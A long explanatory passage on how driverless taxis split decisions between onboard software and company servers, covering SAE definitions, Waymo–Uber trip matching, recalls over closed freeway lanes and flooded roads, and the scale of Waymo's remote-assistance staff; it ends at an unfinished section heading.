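# Remote assistance, fleet management and trip matching for driverless vehicles, and their effect on safety

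## What the car decides and what the servers decide

A driverless taxi's onboard sensors and software steer it, brake it and track what is on the road. Company servers choose the passenger, the destination and the part of the city where the car works. When the car meets something its software cannot interpret, the servers connect it to a person in an operations centre, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Driverless trucks work in much the same way.

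"Server-side platform" here means the off-vehicle software and staff that match trips, manage the fleet and handle requests for help. This part of the system has no settled name. Trip matching is the choice of which vehicle, if any, serves a ride request. Fleet management covers where vehicles go between trips, when they charge, which areas they must avoid and when they return to a depot. Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. Although SAE is a standards body, J3016 defines terms without imposing requirements, and each manufacturer assigns its own system a level of automation.

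### The driving task and its limits

J3016 divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go, and which route to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. Operational effort is making the split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that keep a car in its lane or help it avoid a sudden obstacle. The dynamic driving task includes all tactical and operational effort, including watching the road and responding to it, but excludes strategic effort. A company can therefore accurately say that its car does all the driving while its servers decide where the car goes.

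An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its designers built it for, including places, road types, weather, time of day and sometimes features such as visible lane lines. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Driverless taxis are Level 4 systems on SAE's scale of zero to five. Within its ODD, a Level 4 ADS does the driving and handles the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the car is about to leave its ODD. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over in those situations.

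When a Level 4 car cannot or should not continue its trip, its fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to base, depending on the fault and the surroundings. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a stop does not by itself reduce risk to an acceptable level. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this way of stopping could count as unsafe.

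### One ride, from request to charger

In J3016, a person or a program "dispatches" a driverless car by checking that it is ready for the road and then engaging its automated driving system (ADS). A single dispatch can cover a whole day of trips, whereas in ordinary speech the word means sending one car to one address. A car that a rider requests in the evening may therefore have been dispatched hours earlier.

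A rider can take as long as she likes to request a trip. A server program then checks whether the company can accept it. SAE International lists the authorisation of each trip, including payment, among fleet operations. For a Level 4 car, the program must also check that both ends of the trip and a route between them lie inside the car's operational design domain (ODD). The program can take a few seconds because no moving vehicle depends on the answer. The car's automated driving system (ADS) also permits operation only within its ODD, and it must determine when a change in conditions calls for the fallback. If heavy rain starts after the server has approved the trip, the car must deal with it.

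Another program matches the request to a vehicle. A delay at this step makes the rider wait longer. Either a server or a computer in the car can then plan the route. J3016 treats route planning as strategic even when navigation software does it, so where the route is computed does not change who does the driving. The car needs a route before it pulls out, and any revised route before the first junction where the new route differs from the old one.

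Once the car is moving, the automated driving system (ADS) makes the time-critical decisions. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into three stages. In the Sense stage, the software locates the car, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move. In the Plan stage, it picks a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed profile along that path. In the Act stage, controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and braking. For a pickup, the server supplies the location, but the ADS finds a gap among the parked cars at the kerb when it arrives, as part of its manoeuvre planning.

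When a driverless car reaches a lane that a road crew has coned off, it must slow and stop within moments, and nobody outside the car can help with that. Seven companies described how their vehicles handle such situations in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no one responds to a request for help from one of the company's driverless trucks, the truck should remain safe anyway, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Delay is one reason for designing it that way. May Mobility reports a latency of 100 to 140 milliseconds between its vehicles and its Michigan centre, and Nuro reports a total delay of "just a few hundred milliseconds". At 30 miles per hour a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, before the person watching the screen has begun to react.

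Once the car has stopped, the ADS sends a request for help. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, the request describes the situation and includes a plan proposed by the ADS. Server software typically assigns the request to a remote agent, the person who gives the help. Agents normally answer within seconds; Waymo, the largest operator among the seven, reports an average of "a matter of seconds". Because the car is already stationary, a slow answer doesn't threaten a collision the way slow braking would, but the car still blocks the road and other drivers have to get round it.

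The agent looks at the camera images and decides what to advise. According to Motional's letter, the agent may approve the proposed plan or suggest another, such as two successive lane changes to reach an outer lane. The ADS checks its surroundings as it carries out the plan and holds still if something is in the way. May Mobility's ADS can likewise reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. The agent takes seconds to decide and works from slightly old images, while the ADS takes fractions of a second and uses live sensor data. These are the companies' accounts of their own designs, written for a senator who had asked pointed questions. If advice does not free the car, Motional may send staff to it, which takes minutes.

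At the destination, the ADS finds a place to stop and the rider gets out. A server program then chooses whether to send the car to another rider, a charger or the depot. It can take minutes to choose, as long as the car isn't stopped somewhere awkward. The ADS drives the empty car there, with decisions split between the car and the servers as before. When the car's service ends, someone disengages the ADS, and the next dispatch restarts the cycle.

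### Assistance, driving and monitoring

The agent in that ride gave remote assistance. SAE International defines this as a remote human giving a driverless vehicle "information or advice" when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the vehicle can continue its trip. The ADS performs the entire driving task throughout. The agent may give the car new goals, but choosing its destination or when a trip starts is dispatch, even when the same employee does both jobs.

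Remote driving is the real-time performance of part or all of the driving task, or of the fallback, by a person who is not in the driver's seat. The remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear, and can overrule the ADS on all of these. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under SAE, built on the distinction two years later. Its *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (AVSC, 2023) describes assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". It also adds a trigger for assistance. When circumstances exceed what the ADS is designed to handle, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can then request help. The document lists data an assistant may need and makes suggestions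 on training, which AVSC covered in a separate best practice in August 2026 (AVSC, 2026). Aurora states that it "led the charge" for these definitions. Firms that benefit from a clear distinction between advising and driving therefore helped to define it, which is a reason to test the distinction but doesn't make it wrong.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, observe that remote assistance needs less bandwidth than remote driving and tolerates more delay, because nobody is steering the car over the network. But they argue that assistance usually works only after the car has stopped, whereas a remote driver could take over while it is still moving. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.

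Remote monitoring is the least settled of the three terms. J3016 defines monitoring in general, as real-time sensing and processing of data by a human or a machine to operate a vehicle or support its operation, but has no entry for remote monitoring. EUCAD Symposium's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of slides from a European meeting on automated driving, lists it alongside assistance and dispatch and defines it as watching the vehicle's state, continuously or at intervals, to identify problems and respond promptly. Shi and colleagues do not treat it as a separate category, because they hold that a person can monitor effectively only with a defined purpose, which will be either assistance or driving. The British standards body, BSI (2023), counts watching the road from beyond line of sight, ready for an immediate safety-critical intervention, as remote driving in itself, so an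 employee who never touches a control could be called a remote driver in Britain but only an observer elsewhere.

### Three commands at the boundary

An agent who tells the car "the lane is closed" is giving it information, which every definition above treats as assistance. If a server program sends the same closure to the whole fleet before any car arrives, the message belongs to fleet management, because no human is responding to an event. News of a closure makes the car more cautious, but other information can make it less cautious. In SAE's example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and the agent sees on camera that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car then no longer treats the object as an obstacle, so if the agent has misread the picture, the car may have lost its reason to stop.

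The instruction "follow this path" is harder to classify. J3016 treats it as assistance, with the example of a person who supplies a new path around construction that the ADS then drives. Zoox, which operates robotaxis in the United States, tells Markey that its agents may suggest a path and that the ADS determines whether and how to follow it. But planning a manoeuvre is a tactical function, and J3016 includes tactical functions in the driving task. The drafters of UN vehicle regulations have had the same difficulty. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace a passage about their failure to agree on definitions. The proposed text describes an ADS that needs support for tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire driving task. An ADS can do both only if a suggested path is an input to its own planning, which it remains free to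 change or refuse.

Shi and colleagues turn this condition into a test based on where the vehicle's software processes the person's input. They count the person as assisting if the input enters at the Sense or Plan stage, and as driving if it goes directly to the controllers or actuators of the Act stage. The result does not depend on the agent's equipment. For example, an agent could turn a steering wheel to show how he would pass a doubtful object, and the software could use that input as a hint about the object without turning the car's wheels in response. The test is clear, but an outsider cannot apply it by watching the agent or the car, and needs either access to the vehicle's software or trust in the company's description of it.

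The instruction "move forward slowly" is assistance if it leaves the ADS to plan the movement and brake for a pedestrian, but it is remote driving, even at walking pace, if it goes straight to the actuators as a throttle command. Waymo, which says that no one can drive its cars remotely, has a tool with which an agent could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour and fixed steering angles. Tesla lists a short "nudge" among its agents' commands, separately from the direct control it allows as a last resort. Neither company's letter specifies the stage at which the car processes these inputs. Shi and colleagues also discuss an earlier proposal for a further category, remote intervention, for acts such as releasing a car to continue or ordering a safe stop, which override the ADS but are not sustained driving.

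SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) classes a vehicle as Level 3 if it relies on a remote person to drive it past an obstruction, and as Level 4 if it receives instructions and completes the pass on its own. These levels describe who performs the driving task, but safety may also depend on how the car handles bad advice. Companies argue that bad advice cannot do much harm because the automated driving system (ADS) checks every suggestion against what its sensors detect. Shi and colleagues accept this only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the ADS is designed for. Outside the ODD, they argue, an assistant who declares an area drivable may lead the software to ignore an object it had already detected, in a place where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. They therefore want a person to keep watching for as long as the car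 is outside the ODD. Brettin and colleagues add that if the connection degrades during that time, neither the ADS nor the remote operator may be able to bring the car to a proper stop.

These arguments are based on how the systems are designed, and we can test them against the record of commercial service. Can what the servers send to a driverless car make it unsafe, even while the car controls its own steering and brakes?

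## Matching riders and managing the fleet: Waymo vehicles on Uber

In Austin and Atlanta, anyone who wants a driverless Waymo ride has to request it through Uber, the ride-hailing app, which otherwise sends cars with human drivers. Uber's software matches passengers with Waymo's cars, so it helps determine which streets the cars drive on and when, though it does not steer or brake them. This can affect safety because a car that can handle nearly all of those trips can still get into trouble on the others.

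### Two companies and one fleet

Uber and Waymo agreed in a joint statement in September 2024 that Uber would "exclusively manage and dispatch" a fleet of electric Jaguar I-PACE cars fitted with Waymo's ADS (Fortune, 2024). "Dispatch" has its everyday meaning here, not SAE's. Waymo, which owns the cars, assigned cleaning, repair and "other general depot operations" to Uber, and kept the testing and operation of the ADS, roadside assistance and part of rider support (Waymo, 2024). By the Atlanta launch in June 2025, Uber was also responsible for charging and Waymo for real-time monitoring, according to Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city*.

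Uber and Waymo both handle rider support. A passenger can ask for help in the Uber app or on the car's screen. Waymo's staff may call into the cabin if a rider has reached the car but is slow to start the trip. Waymo refers riders who have left something in the car to Uber's support team.

This arrangement was still in effect in November 2026, but Waymo plans to offer rides through its own app in both cities from January 2028. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* describes that date as Waymo's exit from the partnership. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) reports Uber's position that hundreds of Waymo cars will stay on its app until at least May 2028, when the contract ends. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, blames the way Uber matches riders with cars. Uber cannot guarantee a driverless car and sends a human driver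 when no Waymo is nearby, which she called "a little bit of a crapshoot". Uber says it offered to add a separate robotaxi option to its app, but Waymo reportedly declined.

### From request to offer

Before matching, the software checks whether a Waymo may serve the request. Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now* lists the conditions for riders. The request must be for an UberX, Uber Green, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric. Riders who request a larger car or a shared ride aren't offered a Waymo, which seats four because the driver's seat is off limits. Teen accounts don't qualify, and neither do trips to or from Austin-Bergstrom or Hartsfield-Jackson airports. Riders can switch on a preference for autonomous vehicles, which improves their chances of getting one but doesn't guarantee it. When the software finds a match, the app notifies the rider, who confirms before the car sets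 out. The rider has seven minutes to board after the car arrives.

Few of these conditions concern the car's ability to drive. The airport rule may have more to do with permission than with traffic. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) explains that its access to airports typically depends on permits and contracts with each airport authority, and that airports already regulate where every kind of taxi picks up and drops off passengers. Waymo had authorisation at five Californian airports when it wrote. It also asks the CPUC to lift California's ban on carrying unaccompanied minors in driverless cars, arguing that the risks are much the same as in other transport. The service area also depends on permits. In August 2026 CPUC (2026) dealt with Waymo's request for approval of an updated passenger safety plan, which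 accompanied an expansion that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already approved.

A request that fails any eligibility condition never reaches a car, so checking eligibility provides protection with little effort. But the check can only use what the companies know before the trip starts.

### Choosing which car goes to which rider

Suppose several eligible riders are waiting and several Waymos are free. Write t(i, j) for the minutes car i needs to reach rider j. Let x(i, j) equal 1 if the software sends car i to rider j, and 0 if it does not. The software then has to

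minimise the sum of t(i, j) × x(i, j) over all permitted pairs (i, j),

on condition that each rider gets exactly one car and no car gets more than one rider. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. A small example has two cars and two riders, with these pickup times:

| | Rider A | Rider B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Car 2 | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

The obvious method of matching the nearest pair first can increase the total time cars spend driving to pickups. If car 1 goes to rider A, 3 minutes away, car 2 has to drive 9 minutes to rider B, for a total of 12. If the cars swap riders, car 1 reaches B in 5 minutes and car 2 reaches A in 4, for a total of 9. Rider A waits one minute longer, but rider B waits four minutes less, and the cars spend three fewer minutes driving empty to pickups.

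Two cars can be matched with two riders in only two ways, which are easy to compare by hand. Ten cars and ten riders can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. A company also has to decide how long to collect requests before matching them. Waiting a few more seconds gives the software more pairs to choose from, but makes everyone wait longer.

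The example illustrates the problem and does not describe Uber's code. Waymo tells riders only that its fleet "prioritizes ride requests that are close by to an available Waymo vehicle", which would be true of either method.

Now suppose that rider B's trip needs a freeway and that Waymo has cleared car 2 for freeways but not car 1. Car 1 can no longer be matched with rider B, so the only way to serve both riders is to send car 1 to A and car 2 to B. The total wait is then 12 minutes, three minutes more than without the safety rule.

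### Why the freeway rule should not have a price

Keeping the pair in the calculation with a penalty of, say, ten minutes works on a quiet evening but can fail when demand rises. On the quiet evening, sending car 1 to B scores 9 + 10 = 19 minutes, so the software chooses the permitted assignment at 12. When demand rises, the nearest freeway-cleared cars fill up, and car 2 is 20 minutes from B instead of 9. The permitted assignment then takes 3 + 20 = 23 minutes while the other still scores 19, so the software sends car 1 onto the freeway, even though it is no better at driving there than before.

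The penalty fails because it puts crash risk and a rider's patience on the same scale, although demand changes only the rider's patience. The pressure to relax the rule is greatest on busy evenings, which may also have the heaviest traffic. A very large penalty would give the same results as a ban as long as some permitted assignment existed. But if neither car had freeway clearance, a program required to serve both riders would send one of the cars anyway, however large the penalty. A hard constraint never allows an uncleared car to be matched with a freeway trip, so it needs a companion rule that lets the software leave a rider without a Waymo. This is easy on Uber, where rider B can have a human driver. In a city where Waymo runs its own app, rider B has to wait or find another way home.

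The matching software shouldn't send Waymos onto roads the company has not cleared just because the queue gets longer. Waymo can weigh the risks of driverless and human-driven trips when it decides where its cars may go. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the claim is right, moving riders from Waymos to human-driven Ubers could put them in more danger. That is a reasonable objection, but the figure covers only trips Waymo has allowed its cars to make, so we can infer little from it about their safety on uncleared roads.

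When matching riders with cars, a company should weigh many other factors, such as waiting time, empty mileage, and wear on a car that has already worked all day. It can trade these off against each other as demand changes without exposing anyone to a hazard it has already ruled out.

In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo and Uber both have to keep the permitted set up to date, because Waymo knows what its ADS can handle and Uber has the riders' requests. Their pages for riders do not explain which company's software removes the forbidden pairs. As a second safeguard, the car checks that it is inside its ODD, but this check and the matching software's check can fail together if both rely on the same faulty map.

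### Closed freeways

Only some of Waymo's cars can drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo completed for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, covers only those cars, 3,871 in total. It describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the fleet recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

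The remedy included new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Outside the car, Waymo improved how it identified planned roadworks and allowed remote agents to do more if a car entered a construction zone anyway. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The incursions resumed, and the November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. One vehicle also tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them. From 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after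 construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and noted that they had continued after the company's earlier corrective actions.

Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its US markets. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists Austin among the five markets that had offered them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed a recall on 19 November while still working on a lasting remedy. The recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

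In the worked example, this would also remove car 2's freeway clearance. Rider B could then get a Waymo only if the software found a route on ordinary streets and she accepted it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that such routes can change the length and cost of a ride.

Closing freeways to the cars is crude, but it requires very little of the ADS, because a car that never joins a freeway cannot drive into a closed lane on one. The June remedy required much more, because it returned cars to roads with cones and relied on new software to recognise the cones. Its list of planned works could help only with closures entered in advance. When a highway patrol officer decides to slow traffic, no server has a record of the restriction, so the car has to recognise it by itself.

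### Flooded roads

The recall over flooded roads shows the same division between what a car detects and where the servers allow it to go. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also completed by Waymo, records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, during severe weather.

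So the sensors had worked, and the failure was in how the software responded to the warning. Waymo did not have a corrected driving system ready, and on the same day it restricted where and in what conditions its cars could drive. The recall filing describes "weather-related operational controls" and map changes that kept the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo applied the restrictions to all 3,791 cars in the recall that day, and its Safety Board decided on a formal recall four days later. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, the final remedy was still under development.

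An ordinary recall can leave some owners driving defective cars for months before they visit a dealer. Waymo owns its fleet, so it could act within hours and had no owners to notify. The measure made the cars less likely to encounter deep water on fast roads, though their software could presumably still misjudge it. A car could still encounter deep water if a cloudburst was not forecast or a flood-prone road was missing from the map.

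A weather restriction on Waymos reduces the number of cars available on Uber, possibly while riders are waiting in the rain. Infobae, citing the Financial Times, reports that Uber had complained about Waymos suddenly going out of service in bad weather. Uber has a commercial reason to object. But if a car is unsafe on flooded roads, it should be withdrawn immediately, and the restriction should hold even when a partner complains about reliability.

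Outsiders have less chance to examine such decisions. Waymo changed its cars' permitted scope on 20 April, and the recall filing made the change public about ten days later. In its January filing, Waymo had told the CPUC that California did not need to require public disclosure when a company modifies its ODD, because the DMV already publishes a description of each company's ODD. This is a fair objection to duplicate paperwork, but it is less convincing for restrictions that change with the weather, which a general description may not capture.

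### Pickup points and empty cars

The server's choice of pickup location limits where the ADS can stop. A wide street with empty parking spaces has many acceptable places to stop, but on a narrow street with full kerbs the ADS may have to block a lane or drive on. If it blocks a lane, it may stay there for a while because of Uber's seven-minute allowance. Moving the pickup point round the corner would mean a short walk for the rider, but it could solve a problem that the ADS could not solve by parking better.

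Between trips, the servers assign an empty car a place to wait. Sending it towards likely customers shortens the next pickup, but it also adds traffic and exposes the car to hazards. The car in the San Antonio flood was empty, and so was a Waymo that caught fire in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 after driving into a firework. A human driver without a passenger can go home if the streets look bad, but an empty Waymo continues to its destination until the ADS stops it or somebody changes the destination.

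A decision that is harmless for one car can cause trouble when the servers repeat it for many. In May 2026 dozens of empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing technology, according to an Automotive World report that Infobae summarises. Neither company has published a detailed account, so this remains Waymo's allegation against a partner it was preparing to leave. The ADS in each car plays only a limited part in such a problem. It can drive correctly down a quiet street and find a space, but a street with room for two waiting cars may have none for the next twenty. Software can prevent the jam by counting the cars already heading there.

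The dispute also makes the incident harder to investigate. If Uber supplied the destinations and Waymo's cars drove to them, an investigator would need both companies' records to find out which instruction caused the build-up and whether anyone could have cancelled it.

### Charging, and the night of 4 July

Waymo's cars are electric, and every trip uses some of the charge the next one needs. The matching software should therefore remove any car that cannot finish the trip and then get to a charger. An allowance for delay makes the condition stricter:

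charge at the start ≥ energy for the pickup and the trip + energy to reach a charger + (power used while stationary × delay allowed for).

The last term is easy to underestimate. Even a stationary car needs power for its computers, sensors, and heating or air conditioning. If these systems drew 3 kilowatts (an invented figure), two hours stationary in a traffic jam would use 6 kilowatt-hours.

On 4 July 2026, Waymos got stuck in San Francisco traffic when crowds who had watched the fireworks from the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, left at the same time. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded and that some needed towing after their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number affected at around a dozen. Neither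 article establishes how many batteries ran out.

Waymo attributed part of the congestion to unplanned road closures. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports that Waymo's roadside team worked with the city's emergency centre to clear the cars. But bystanders said that Waymos that still had power blocked the road at random and got stuck in a roundabout. One driver spent two hours in the queue. Mayor Daniel Lurie later contacted the state about Waymo's part in the gridlock, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

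The press accounts do not give each car's charge when it entered the Presidio. The software may have sent out cars with too little reserve charge, or the reserve may have been sensible for an ordinary evening. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, and some of their cars could have run out of fuel or charge too. But fireworks displays are scheduled weeks ahead, even if the road closures are not. A company could require a larger reserve for trips to the area that night, limit the number of cars inside it, or move the pickup points to its edge. Each of these would mean fewer rides at a time of heavy demand. Keeping every car ready for a two-hour jam all year would lose far more rides, because cars would sit at chargers on hundreds of nights without such a jam.

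Once a car with a low battery is in the queue, the ADS cannot drive it through the traffic to a charger. It might pull over, if there is space, so that the car blocks less of the road when the battery runs out. Once the battery is empty, the car cannot act on a remote agent's advice, and someone has to bring a tow truck through the same traffic.

Waymo runs its own service in San Francisco, but a similar night in Austin or Atlanta would involve both companies, because Uber handles the charging there and Waymo provides roadside assistance. Uber could save a little money at the depot by putting less charge in the cars, and Waymo could then have to pay much more to collect those that stop. Requiring a minimum battery level that both companies can check would reduce that incentive.

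### Calling cars back

The last instruction the servers can give is to end the day's work and send the cars to a depot. A recalled car takes no more riders, but its ADS still needs a usable route to the depot and has to handle every junction along it, including those that prompted the recall.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo began returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. It suspended the ride service shortly before 6 p.m. and hurried to park the remaining cars or bring them in. The company has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information about the dark traffic signals. Parking a car where it is avoids a drive across the affected area but requires a space out of traffic. Sending it back clears the street, but many cars may converge on the same few entrances, and a depot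 without electricity cannot recharge them.

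## Waymo's remote assistance: advice the car may reject

Road and weather restrictions keep a Waymo away from hazards the company has foreseen. The car can still meet oddly placed cones, a blocked lane or an ambulance with its lights on, and its software may be unable to interpret them. Waymo employs people to help in these cases, a service it calls remote assistance or fleet response. Most of what the public knows about this service comes from Waymo.

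### From a request to the next movement

Waymo's letter to Markey says that a car's automated driving system (ADS) requests help in ambiguous situations where more context might be useful, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". A request therefore doesn't always mean that the car is stuck, since sometimes the ADS already has a workable plan and uses the agent's answer as a second check. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as those to check whether the cabin is empty or clean.

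The ADS keeps control of the car while it waits for a remote agent's reply. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, for instance because the scene has changed. If so, the number of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on people, but Waymo does not publish that number.

Server software looks for a free agent certified for that type of request. An agent's account opens only the tools the agent has passed a test on, and agents cannot access the system that enforces this. Someone certified only to check cabins should therefore never receive a request for a path around a truck.

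According to Waymo's 2024 explainer *Fleet response*, the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras alongside a three-dimensional view of the objects the car's software has detected. By comparing the two, she may notice something the software has missed, such as a cone. She can also rewind the video, which helps if the cause of the problem has moved out of view.

Most exchanges consist of a question and an answer. When cones at a construction site are arranged unusually, the ADS may ask the agent which lane they are meant to close. The agent can influence the car's path indirectly by marking a lane as closed, or directly by asking the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex situations, the agent can propose a whole path.

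The ADS checks a proposed path against its live sensor data and can reject the path or wait. Waymo says it tests this behaviour before every software release. The exchange with the agent typically lasts seconds. Once the car moves on, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. If advice does not get the car moving, Waymo's roadside staff may have to drive it away.

Where the car waits is less clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he does not know what the ADS does while it awaits assistance. He thinks a car that keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, properly counts as Level 4. He had spent four years pressing for J3016 to set a minimum standard for that condition. He argues that the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymos appeared to stop in junctions and active lanes, shows why it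 needs one. In its letter, written two months after the power cut, Waymo says that the ADS keeps making its own decisions, but not where the car should wait. Waymo tells riders that the car will pull over "or, if necessary, stop in the road".

### Two videos and a harder case

The 2024 explainer includes two video examples. The first shows a Waymo meeting an active emergency vehicle, along with the agent's screen as she gives the ADS more context about the scene. The ADS works out how to drive through it.

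The second video shows a Waymo and a truck on a blocked, narrow street. The ADS does not normally drive across private driveways, so an agent suggests a way to make more room. The ADS detects a cyclist about to enter the suggested path, waits until the way is clear, and then backs the car up. The agent proposes that the car rejoin the road, and it does.

Waymo selected these examples, so they are evidence that the ADS can delay a suggestion, but not of how reliably it does so. The cyclist is also a fairly easy test, since the sensors can detect a cyclist without help. If the agent named the wrong lane in answer to the question about the cones, the ADS would have little to check the answer against, because it sent the question when it could not tell which lane was closed. It should still brake for a worker standing in the lane, but it may have no basis for rejecting the lane itself. The ability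 to reject advice therefore probably protects people better against collisions than against mistakes about signs, signals and closures.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to the line between advising and driving. He argues that providing "one additional input" is enough to make someone a driver, and suggests one could say that a Waymo drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it seeks help, then returns to Level 4. But Level 2 requires a human to supervise the driving and be ready to intervene at once. A Waymo agent cannot do this, because she has no brake and sees the road with a delay of a fraction of a second. Koopman's objection is stronger in the example of the cones, where the agent helps interpret the road, though SAE still calls this assistance.

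### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some agents worked in the Philippines. He had no precise figures, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Waymo published numbers thirteen days later, in the letter and in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). It had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half the agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. They worked from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. If one centre fails, the system reassigns its work to another.

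Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* turned these numbers into roughly one agent for every 41 cars, though the division gives about 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the 70 agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis. A reader could easily picture a person in front of 43 screens. On Waymo's account, however, an agent has no cars of her own and watches none of them between requests. The number of agents Waymo needs depends on how many requests reach them and how long each one takes:

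agents busy on average = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

In February Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 2,400 an hour. Suppose that every ride produced one request that an agent had to answer, which is an invented rate. If each request took 30 seconds, 20 of the 70 agents would be busy on average. If each took two minutes, the work would need 80 agents and the queue would keep growing, even though the ratio of cars to agents had not changed. Real demand also varies with the time of day, and one event can make many cars send requests at once.

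The figure of 70 also counts people on duty at any one time, so Waymo must employ several times as many. Filling 70 seats around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people at 40 hours each, before allowing for breaks and holidays.

Agents look at a car only after it sends a request, so the ADS must first detect that something is ambiguous. If it classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it will not send a request, and the car could drive into the roadworks even while all 70 agents are free. Adding staff would not fix this. Continuous monitoring might catch such a mistake, but someone watching 43 cars at once would probably miss many too.

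Waymo has grown since February. It provided 500,000 paid rides a week in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion* (2026). In September it launched in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I feel safer around a Waymo* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that month, and that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carry no passenger. An empty car can need help too, so the number of rides is only a rough guide to the agents' workload.

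The November recall covered 4,488 cars, so the figure of 70, which Axios was still reporting at the end of March, dates from when the fleet was smaller. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, and that it will adjust staffing as they fall further. If they do, the number of agents need not rise in proportion to the number of cars.

### The Event Response Team

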